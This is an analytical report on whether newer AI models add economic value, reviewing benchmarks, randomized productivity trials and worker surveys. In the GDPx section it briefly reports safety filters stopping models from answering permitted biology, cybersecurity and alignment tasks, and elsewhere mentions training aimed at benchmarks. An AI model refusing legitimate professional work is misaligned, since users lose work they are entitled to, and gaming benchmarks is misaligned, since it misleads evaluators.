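Between the first two models, the index rose by 6.6 points and the automation rate by 3.8 percentage points. Between the last two, the index rose by 0.8 points and the automation rate by 9.5 percentage points. Someone who judged Fable 5 by the index alone would have missed most of its advantage in this kind of work. The comparison is rough because the index scores for the OpenAI models are for their more powerful Pro versions, so the true gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is probably larger than 0.8 points.

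Some of the improvement also came from the setup. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent to critique each piece of work before the first agent revised it. It allowed up to $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. If every project had reached its limit, each success would have cost about $600 with Opus 4.8 and $950 with Fable 5, not counting the cost of paying someone to pick out the good work. These are upper bounds because most projects cost less than the limit, but doubling a model's success rate does not necessarily make each finished project cheaper.

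Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center adjusted the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier AI systems and then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
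| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models correctly but greatly exaggerated the gain over earlier systems. It also understated the gap between the two newer models. Opus 4.8 completed a third more projects than GPT-5.5 according to the human verdicts, but only 5% more according to the judge. An automated score can therefore overstate the gain from one upgrade and miss most of the gain from the next.

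For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. An AI judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and current agents are still poor at operating that kind of software. The judge therefore has much the same weaknesses as the models it grades.

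### Professional tasks

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, also relies on human experts, but they only say whether they prefer the model's work or the professional's. A model can win with work that still needs changes or lose with work a client would gladly use. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is therefore evidence of better work, but neither score measures the share of work an employer would accept. Both scores are also old.

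*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that GDPval covers 47.8% of work activities, more than any other benchmark in the comparison. All the benchmarks together cover 56.5%. A model could improve at much of the remaining 43.5% without any of these scores changing.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. It argues that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, so a benchmark of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where more intelligence is worth most instead of aiming for broad coverage. The firm's own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 such fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and software engineering. Fourteen specialized data companies helped write the tasks.

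When GDPx launched on November 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, at 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Both led Opus 5.5 by about five points on the general capability index, which looks modest, but Astra's score on GDPx's very difficult tasks was more than 50% higher than Opus 5.5's. The gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 is only about six tasks out of 206, which could easily be chance.

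GDPx shows how much a score depends on decisions about grading. For law and finance, its main ranking gives credit only when a model gets the whole task right. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking with partial credit, because so few models complete those tasks that the stricter rule does little to distinguish one model from another. The partial-credit ranking leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), where safety filters sometimes stop models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from answering.

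Kan and colleagues think either ranking can be defended. The ranking that excludes refusals better measures what the models can do. A biologist deciding whether to buy a subscription needs the ranking that counts refusals, since a model that refuses her request has done none of the work.

GDPx's narrow focus also makes it limited evidence about the investment as a whole. It measures work where a company might pay a high price for a slightly better model. Hundreds of millions of ordinary users have different tasks, and a model could improve greatly at chip design without getting better at writing their emails.

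### Why scores and usefulness part

Much of the explanation is that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks with answers that are easy to check. A computer can run the same tests on a thousand programs in minutes, but there is no simple test for whether documentation is clear or a chart is easy to read. Epoch AI's essay *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* adds a historical reason. In 2016, language model researchers rarely thought of their models as capable of economically useful work, so they may have designed benchmarks as simple, cheap stand-ins for real tasks. Models then improved faster than the researchers expected and mastered these benchmarks before they could do the real work.

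Developers also train models on tasks that computers can grade. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. METR expects this to improve models most at work that can be scored automatically. Of the four patches that passed the tests in its small exercise, only one had a fault in its main functionality, but all four lacked adequate tests and three had poor documentation. Developers aim some training even more directly at the benchmarks, a practice Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high-school student to the SAT.

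METR points out that the gap could narrow if AI judges learned to reward good documentation and clear design during training. The Remote Labor Index suggests this will be difficult. If a judge can't tell a real architectural model from a generated picture, training with that judge would reward generated pictures.

Missing context is another common explanation. A benchmark problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it, whereas an employee has to know which files are out of date, what a client disliked last time, and whom to ask. Epoch AI's tasks require models to gather some of this context themselves. In its graphic-design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style and still produced a cluttered chart, so access to the context was not enough. Missing context also did not explain why the model fell short of the two projects' standards in METR's small exercise, since both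 projects hold all their discussions in public and METR checked that the issues were clear.

As with OSWorld 2.0, partial credit widens the gap between score and usable work for anyone who wants to hand over a whole task. Strict grading can understate progress for people who correct a model's drafts. A model that goes from meeting 40% of each task's requirements to meeting 90% still completes no tasks, but it leaves much less to correct.

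On programming benchmarks, models tend to do worse as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance work, where models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professional longer. They could finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A forecast that models will soon manage tasks twice as long is therefore weak evidence of how many more freelance projects they will complete.

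Scores can also leave out things that matter to the user. The accuracy figures for OSWorld 2.0 don't show that GPT-6 Astra needed about 47% less time per task than its predecessor. Ease of use is even harder to measure, and a new version can be worse to work with. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call OpenAI's newest models "extremely unpleasant to work with", which they blame on very heavy reinforcement learning combined with poor examples in an earlier stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but became less useful in many ways. He still does most of his work with Claude Opus 5.5, which scores about five points lower on the capability index.

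## Do people work faster or better with a newer model?

Many people use a model to help with work they finish themselves, and an upgrade may help them more or less than the model's own scores suggest. The most direct way to find out is a randomized trial, which assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. The groups then start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in results to the condition.

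Most of these trials compare AI with no AI. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, for instance, 1,174 adults solved a business problem either with or without an AI assistant. Such a trial can show how much one model helps, but to measure how much a newer model adds, researchers have to give some people the older model and others the newer one.

Comparing separate trials is a poor way to measure the effect of a better model. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) compares two well-known trials in which AI made call-center staff 14% more productive and writers 40% more productive. The writers' model took roughly ten times as much computation to train, but the jobs were also different, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from the better model.

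### Translators with 13 different models

Merali, an economist at Yale, therefore varied the model within a single trial. In it, 300 professional translators translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and each worked with one of 13 models or without AI. Experienced translators graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a bonus. People without AI took ten minutes per text on average.

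Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Having any model, compared with having none, cut the time by 31% but raised the grade by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. These results suggest that the weakest models did nothing for quality, or even harmed it, while the strongest improved it. Most of this difference would not show up in a simple comparison of AI with no AI.

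The time savings went mainly to slower translators. Everyone had first translated a text without AI. Those who took longer than the median on that text later saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved 4.9%. An employer whose staff are already quick will probably save less time than average by upgrading.

The largest model in the trial was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 44 points below the current record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results are good evidence that better models helped translators up to 2024, but they can't show whether the gains continued at the same rate after that.

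### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. All of them had at least a year of experience, earned more than $40,000 a year and had passed a screening survey that turned away about 90% of applicants. The 13 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Participants used them in a plain chat window, where the models could read and write text but not run code or use other software.

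The nine tasks, three for each profession, took about 26 minutes each on average. One was to choose a steel supplier for a construction project, and another was to judge whether a new checkout page had increased an online shop's sales. Each task paid $15, or $30 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

The table gives the main results for speed, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors:

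| Comparison | Change in time per task | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One year of model progress, all tasks | −8% | −15% to −0.5% |
| One year of model progress, analytical tasks | −10.7% | −19% to −2% |
| One year of model progress, tasks needing tools | −4.8% | −16% to +8% |
| Ten times the training compute, all tasks | −6% | −16% to +6% |

An 8% saving on a 25-minute task is two minutes. Someone who spends ten hours a week on such tasks and values their time at $40 an hour would gain $32 a week from a model a year newer. Across the range, the gain would run from about $2 to about $59 a week.

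Merali also extrapolates the 8% to the whole U.S. economy, so it matters how the trial produced it. The analysis dates each model by how many months after ChatGPT's November 2022 launch it was released, and puts the people who had no AI, roughly a third of the sample, at month zero. Even if every model from 2023 to 2025 had saved people the same amount of time, a line through the data would still slope downward, because the people without AI are all at the start and everyone with AI comes later. Some of the 8% may therefore come from having AI at all rather than from having a newer model.

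The grades show how this can happen. On the analytical tasks, the same method gives an improvement of about 0.38 points per year of model progress, which is very unlikely to be chance. But among the people who had a model, those whose model was trained with more compute got no better grades. The simplest explanation is that most of the apparent yearly improvement in grades came from having AI at all, though this isn't proof, because compute and release date are different things. Average time was about 27 minutes without AI and 25 with it, a small difference that could be chance, so it is unclear how much of the 8% is due to this problem.

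The comparison by training compute excludes people who worked without AI, so it is a cleaner test of whether a better model helps more. In this comparison, ten times the compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the p-value was about 0.31. If compute made no difference, about three in ten such trials would still show a gap this large by chance. The estimates also varied by profession, with analysts and managers faster with larger models and consultants slower, although none of these three results is distinguishable from zero either.

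This weakens the paper's estimate of where the improvement came from. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period. If each tenfold increase saves 6% of the time, that growth would save 4.8% a year. Merali therefore attributes 56% of the total gain to compute and the remaining 44% to better algorithms. Merali acknowledges that the split is uncertain, and the range in the table is wide enough that compute could account for all of the gain or none of it. The split matters to investors because most of the capital spending goes to compute.

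The difference between analytical tasks and tasks needing tools, such as drawing up a project timeline in a spreadsheet or pulling figures out of long PDF reports, is also fragile. After adjusting for participants' background, ability and experience with AI, the yearly savings are 10.5% for analytical tasks and 9.6% for tasks needing tools. Even if the original difference were real, it would be weak evidence about today's agents, because they can open the files and fill in the spreadsheet themselves, while the models in this trial could only describe how to do it.

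The largest figures in the paper are for pay per minute, where Merali reports that people with AI earned 81% more than people without it ($1.24 against $0.69). But the $0.69 is the baseline of a statistical adjustment. People without AI actually averaged $0.98, and the unadjusted gain is about 50%.

Even 50% seems odd when average time barely fell. A few very fast workers probably pulled up average pay per minute. If two people each take 25 minutes on a $15 task, they earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average time is the same, but their average pay is $1.67 a minute. For an employer who pays by the hour, average time is the relevant measure, not average pay per minute.

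### Better drafts, but the same finished work

For the analytical tasks, the graders also marked work that the models produced alone from the task instructions. Each tenfold increase in compute raised these grades by about half a point. People who worked with the models got about the same grade whichever model they had.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
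| Weakest models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with a model | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5–6 |

People who used a weak model improved on its draft, but people who used a strong one handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. Merali concludes that users in effect limit the gain from better models. If that is right, much of what developers spend on raising quality is wasted when people edit the output.

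The evidence that users lost all of the models' improvement is weaker than the flat average suggests, because it comes from only 167 pieces of work. The 95% range for the effect of ten times the compute runs from a loss of about 0.33 points to a gain of about 0.27. That excludes the half-point gain the models made alone, but just includes a gain like the translators' 0.25 points. Grades would have risen by about that much if half the participants had handed in the model's answer unchanged and the other half had ignored it. So users clearly lost some of the improvement, but they may not have lost all of it.

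In a blog post about the trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali writes that the cause is unknown and that the experiment wasn't designed to find it. One possible cause is the bonus, which gave people no reason to aim higher than 5 and might explain why those with the strongest models didn't reach 6. But it can't explain an average of 4.3, because anyone with a draft worth 6 could have doubled their pay by submitting it.

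In the translation trial, where the bonus started at a grade of 6, better models did lead to better grades. Perhaps the higher threshold made the translators work harder. But translators can also compare a draft with the original sentence by sentence, which makes the draft easier to judge. It is much harder to decide whether a memo about a public-relations crisis deserves a 4 or a 6.

Some participants may never have seen a draft that would have scored 6, because a person using a chat window decides what to paste in and may ask for only part of the answer. The models that worked alone received the full instructions. A tool that reads the whole assignment itself would remove this difference, so the trial probably exaggerates how much users lose with current agents, though nobody can tell by how much.

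The short tasks may also have affected the results. Participants earned a fixed amount per task, so every extra minute of reading reduced their hourly pay. They also had only one practice attempt with their model, while someone who has used a model for months has had time to learn when its draft doesn't need changes.

Lijo's analysis of checking also predicts flat quality, because people check better drafts less closely and so let through the same share of errors. But it doesn't predict that people will make good drafts worse, because checking in that analysis only removes errors. Underrating the AI fits the results better. Qi and Wang show that workers who underrate an AI put too much of their own effort into each project, and in this trial the extra effort may have done harm. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants how their model's drafts usually score. If those participants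 edited less and got better grades, giving people that information could lift the cap.

A model that does a task well may also be a poor helper. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had models either do seven kinds of work task themselves or write advice for a weaker model that did them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best adviser, and on average only one model's advice was better than no advice. People might use the advice better than a weak model does, so this is only indirect evidence of how well models help people. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests how well 19 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, work as teammates. It scores each model only on tasks the model can solve alone, yet even the strongest models fall well short of a perfect score.

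Models working alone have kept improving since GPT-5. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares four OpenAI models on the same 615 business questions. The average score rose from 63.9% for GPT-4 Turbo to 84.9% for GPT-5 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4. From the first model to the last, the stricter score for complete answers rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. If the quality of people's finished work really does stay the same, it falls further below what the model produces alone with each release. An employer might then gain more by teaching staff when not to edit the model's work than by buying the next model.

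### Changing what people ask for

Users can also lose part of an improvement by giving a new model the same instructions as the old one. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this with image generators. Each of 1,893 people saw a target picture and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it to a model. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others used the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had. A program scored how closely each result matched the target.

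People with the newer model got closer to the target, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and they did more to refine what they had already written. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model:

| Prompts written for | Model used | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 with its own prompts |
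|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |

With the old prompts, the new model produced only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people changing their prompts. The better prompts helped the old model little because it couldn't follow the extra detail, so the full improvement required both the new model and the better prompts.

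A third group used DALL-E 3 with a feature that automatically rewrote their prompts, which removed 58% of the improvement. The rewrites tended to add details or change the meaning, which is unhelpful to someone who wants an exact copy. An upgrade that includes a feature like this can therefore be less useful than the same model without it.

The later journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds an experiment with different results. Another 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a beer label that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. The newer model improved the logos by more than half a standard deviation. Over 90% of that improvement appeared even with the old prompts, and changes to the prompts accounted for only about 7%. Automatic prompt rewriting, which had made results much worse in the copying task, slightly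 improved the logos.

Much of the difference is probably because the logo task had no exact target. Many different logos can be good, and a better model can produce one without precise directions. The scoring also differed, as a small AI model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the logos in pairs, so the result partly reflects which logos that model tends to rate higher.

Much office work has an exact target, such as a report in the house format or a program that meets a specification. A company that has built fixed prompts into its software and changes only the model could miss a good part of the improvement on such tasks. According to the guidance for Fable 5, prompts written for older models are often too prescriptive, which suggests that this still happens, although the fix may now be to delete instructions rather than add them. The half-and-half split comes from one upgrade between two image models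 that are now years old, so it isn't a reliable rule of thumb for current models.

People in the copying task adapted within 25 minutes without training, and they could see after every attempt how close they were. The consultants and analysts in the office trial learned their grades only after handing in their work, so they had much less to learn from. This may be another reason better models did not improve their grades.

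### Programmers with and without AI

METR's trials with programmers are often taken as evidence that newer models help much more than older ones. The participants were experienced contributors to open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone can read and reuse. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided by chance whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) gives the results of both trials:

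| Trial | Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, AI made the programmers slower, though the size of the slowdown depends on how one averages. Lijo recalculated it from the public data and found that AI added about 19% to the time for a typical task but 24% to the total hours. With a statistical method better suited to so few people, the uncertainty range for the 19% figure just includes zero. Even so, the data offer little evidence of a large time saving.

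The second trial suggests that AI saves time, but both of its ranges include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

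Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten ordinary tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI makes those 10% quicker. She also has one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Across all 11 tasks, AI cuts her time from 40 hours to 20. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran AI agents in the background while working on something else found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR believes the true saving was probably larger than the second trial's estimates. It also thinks AI was likely helping programmers more by early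 2026 than its early-2025 trial had found.

AI's effect on programmers' speed probably did change during 2025, since the ranges from the two trials for the returning programmers overlap only between 2% and 9% slower. But better models may not be the only cause. By August, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become much more common, and the returning programmers had several more months of practice. The pay and the choice of tasks had also changed, and the 47 new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Neither trial randomly assigned people to different models, so the change from 19% slower to 18% faster doesn't measure the value of a better model.

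Selection also makes the two trials harder to compare. As AI improves, people become less willing to work without it, and they keep the tasks where it helps most out of the trials. A series of such trials could therefore show a constant effect while the real effect grew. Giving everyone AI and varying only the model should reduce this problem, since fewer people would mind working with last year's model than with none. It would not eliminate the problem, because a programmer used to the newest model might still hold back the hardest tasks.

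*Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) comes closer to isolating the model's effect by comparing two generations of models inside the same coding tools. With the older models, an app for managing notes needed between 1.67 and 3.33 corrections on average, depending on the tool. With the newer models, a follow-up version of the app needed between 0 and 0.33. In two of the tools, the time the AI spent working also fell by more than 80%.

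These savings come from a familiar type of app, where there was little left to correct. Tests of the code's reliability and ease of maintenance gave mixed results, with slight declines in some tools, so a programmer who maintained the app for years might gain less than the drop in corrections suggests. The comparison was also not a randomized trial of people at work.

Merali is building something closer to that with ECONbench, a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who will do standardized tasks each time a developer releases a major model. If the tasks and type of participant stay the same, the panel could estimate how much a single release adds. It will need many people to detect a gain as small as 8%, though. METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and Lijo calculates that a similar trial would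 need about 1,350 tasks to detect an effect of 10%.

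## Why is time saved worth less than it seems?

In most trials, researchers assign the tasks. At work, people partly choose their own, and they tend to do more of the tasks that AI makes much quicker. How much faster AI makes a person therefore depends on which tasks we count.

A speed uplift is how many times faster a person does a given set of tasks with AI than without it. A value uplift is how many times more valuable their total work is. In May 2026, METR set out how the two are related. Old tasks are what a person would do in a day without AI, and new tasks are what they choose to do once they have it. Under some simplifying assumptions,

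speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on new tasks

### Two tasks and a fixed day

METR's example is a software engineer who writes documents and code changes. Without AI, a document takes her one hour and a code change takes five. AI makes code changes five times faster, so they also take one hour, and it doesn't affect documents. The value of her day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. With this formula, she always does best by spending half her time on each. A ten-hour day keeps the numbers whole:

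| | Documents | Code changes | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 5 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| New tasks | 5 | 5 | 30 | 10 |

AI cuts the old tasks from 10 hours to 6, a speed uplift of 1.67x, and the new tasks from 30 hours to 10, an uplift of 3x. The value of her day rises from √5 (about 2.24) to √25 (5). If someone asks her how long today's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully answer "three times as long", but the value uplift is only 2.24x.

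The inequality also holds for other formulas. With AI, she could finish her old day's work in six hours and spend the other four on more of the same, doing 1.67 times as much of each task. If she picks a different mix of tasks, it must be worth at least that much. Without AI, she could have done a third of the new mix in ten hours. She did her old work instead, so the new mix can't be worth more than three times as much.

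This reasoning assumes that a third of the work has a third of the value, that she knows how long each task takes, and that she chooses her tasks to get the most value. METR notes that the inequality could reverse if people misjudge where AI helps or use it partly to learn how to use it.

For a single incremental gain, the three measures can be almost the same. Suppose a later model cuts the time for a code change from 60 minutes to 50, and the engineer goes from five changes a day to six. The speed uplift is 9.1% on the tasks she did before the upgrade and 10% on the tasks she does after, and the value uplift is 9.5%. The measures differ much more when we compare AI with no AI, or when an upgrade leads people to take on new tasks.

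### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" when a person does it only because AI has made it easy, and such a task adds much less value than the time saved suggests. In *Formal Uplift* (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from their own experience. One of them started building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request, because earlier tools had not saved enough effort to make it worthwhile. Each app might have taken him months by hand, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that he didn't value them very highly.

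Cadillac tasks can greatly inflate a speed uplift. In one of METR's examples, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI (36 + 120), so her speed uplift is 3.9x.

When she started building websites can help show what they are worth to her. Suppose successive models cut the time from 120 hours to 20, then to 6, then to 4, and she built her first one when it took 6. She was willing to give up 6 hours of her usual work for a website but not 20, so a website is worth between 6 and 20 hours of that work to her. Now that a website takes 4 hours, a 40-hour week in which she builds one is worth as much as 42 to 56 hours of her usual work, a value uplift of 1.05x to 1.4x. The model that cut the time from 20 hours to 6 made websites worth building, but if a website is worth only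 7 hours of her usual work, that upgrade gained her the equivalent of one hour.

Some evidence suggests that people often use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of seven employees using Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work by hand. By these estimates, the employees worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on these tasks with AI, which METR treats as a rough upper limit on their productivity gain. In a sample of eight code changes, one employee would not have made 3.5 of them without AI, and those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the sample's estimated time by hand. Anthropic's staff estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Some of that extra work may have been very valuable, so these shares don't show how much of it was worth less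 than the time it would have taken by hand.

Estimates for the whole economy can have the same problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated a productivity gain of about 17% from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, assuming that it cut the time by 80% on tasks that make up 11% of work, weighted by wages. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because people choose what to give the chatbot. A translator may save 80% of the time on the paragraphs she pastes in but much less on the rest of her translation work.

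### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. They reported a median speed uplift of 3x, but a median value uplift of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR asked about value. For example, METR asked how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The answers fit the theory that speed gains overstate value gains, though METR had expected a larger gap.

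METR also asked about other dates, using the same wording each time. The median value uplift was 1.3x for March 2025, as respondents remembered it, and 2x for March 2026. They expected 2.5x by March 2027. If these figures are right, AI made their work about 54% more valuable in 2026 than it had a year earlier. Merali's trial with office workers found only an 8% time saving per year of model progress. The survey covers people who had a year to practice and could use coding agents, so it should show a larger gain, but there are good reasons to doubt its size.

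Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR found others through its staff's professional networks and social media, so this was a convenience sample. People who are enthusiastic about AI may well have been more willing to fill in a long survey about it.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. The trial was centered on March 2025, and the speedup the programmers believed they had gained was close to the 1.3x that survey respondents remember for that month. If respondents exaggerate by the same factor today, the 2x they report for March 2026 is really about 1.3x. Their error could be smaller, since they have had more practice with AI, or larger.

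METR's employees reported the lowest value uplifts of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It judged that agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work for a third person, but that this probably increased speed or quantity more than value.

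### What office workers did with the time

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms over six-month periods between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which can summarize email threads, draft documents and take notes in video meetings. The researchers used data from Microsoft's software to measure how long people spent on each activity.

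The workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, those who used the assistant spent about two hours less in the second half of the study. In an earlier version of the paper, the average saving was 1.3 hours for everyone who received access and 3.6 hours for those who used it in at least half the weeks. The 3.6-hour figure was calculated by attributing the whole saving to those regular users, so the estimate depends heavily on who counts as a user.

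The workers replied to about as many email threads as before, so the time they saved was available for something else. But Dillon and colleagues found no clear change in the time spent in meetings or the number of documents completed. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, and did less email outside working hours. They may have used the quieter time to think harder about the same documents, or they may have had an easier week. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they couldn't see the content of the work. If the workers had an easier week, they benefited, but their employer got no extra output from it.

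During the trial, the models and firms' use of them were both at an early stage. The median participant had only one close colleague with the assistant, and a person can change how she handles her inbox much more easily than how her team runs meetings. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a whole team with current agents would do.

### When one step speeds up

Suppose a new software feature takes ten days to reach customers. An engineer spends four of them writing the code, and the other six go to review, approval and waiting for another team. If AI makes the writing five times faster, the feature takes 6.8 days, which is only about 1.5 times as fast overall. If the next model halves the writing time again, the total falls to 6.4 days, a saving of 6%. Before AI, halving the writing time would have saved 20%. As one step shrinks, further improvements to it matter less because the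 other steps take up more of the total time.

Extra output can also make the slower steps slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer merged into the shared code per month. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the total number of code changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

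| Share of code changes with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company kept up mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. After adjusting for size, changes labeled as AI-written still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than other changes by the same author in the same month. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But the study had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

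In public software projects, by contrast, the median AI-written change was merged faster than the median human-written one in every month studied, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). AI-written changes were also less likely to be reviewed. Among projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of AI-written changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with only 25% of AI-written bug fixes, so maintainers seem to check more carefully where mistakes matter more.

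Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much this increased research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the square-root formula from the document example applies, eight times as much code increases research output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If all other work had to grow in strict proportion to the code, research output could at most double, because the half of the job that isn't coding would be no faster. But researchers would then have no reason to write eight times as much code, so Kwa rules out such a strict bottleneck.

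Kwa's own estimate is around 2.5x, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The true figure could be lower if AI uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first programmer trial, code written with AI was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long, and correcting for a difference like that would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2x. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

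### Reorganizing the work

Companies can also speed up the slow steps, and they may gain more from this than the time they first saved. If the firm with the ten-day feature cuts its approvals from six days to two, the feature takes 2.8 days with AI, which is 3.6 times as fast as at the start. The next model also becomes more useful, since halving the writing time now saves 14% of the total instead of 6%.

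An experiment with 515 fast-growing startups offers some support. All of them received technical training and access to leading AI models, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended general business workshops. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports that the firms shown the case studies found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers than the rest. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

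Revenue rose far more than the number of tasks, which suggests that the firms chose more valuable tasks as well as doing more of them. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm probably gained much less than the average. Young firms can also double their revenue with a few new customers. One startup in the program went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks with four customers. A large company with established procedures would find it harder to change so quickly.

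The experiment also gave both groups access to the same kinds of models, so the extra gain came from knowing how to use them. A skeptic could reasonably conclude that firms would gain more from learning to use their current models than from waiting for better ones. A defender of the spending could reply that firms will also take time to find the best uses of each new model, so early results understate its value.

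Other research suggests that gains take time. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces AI productivity gains to know-how that firms build through practice. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers using industrial AI had losses before gains. At the software company, He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use AI more, so practice may not explain the whole pattern.

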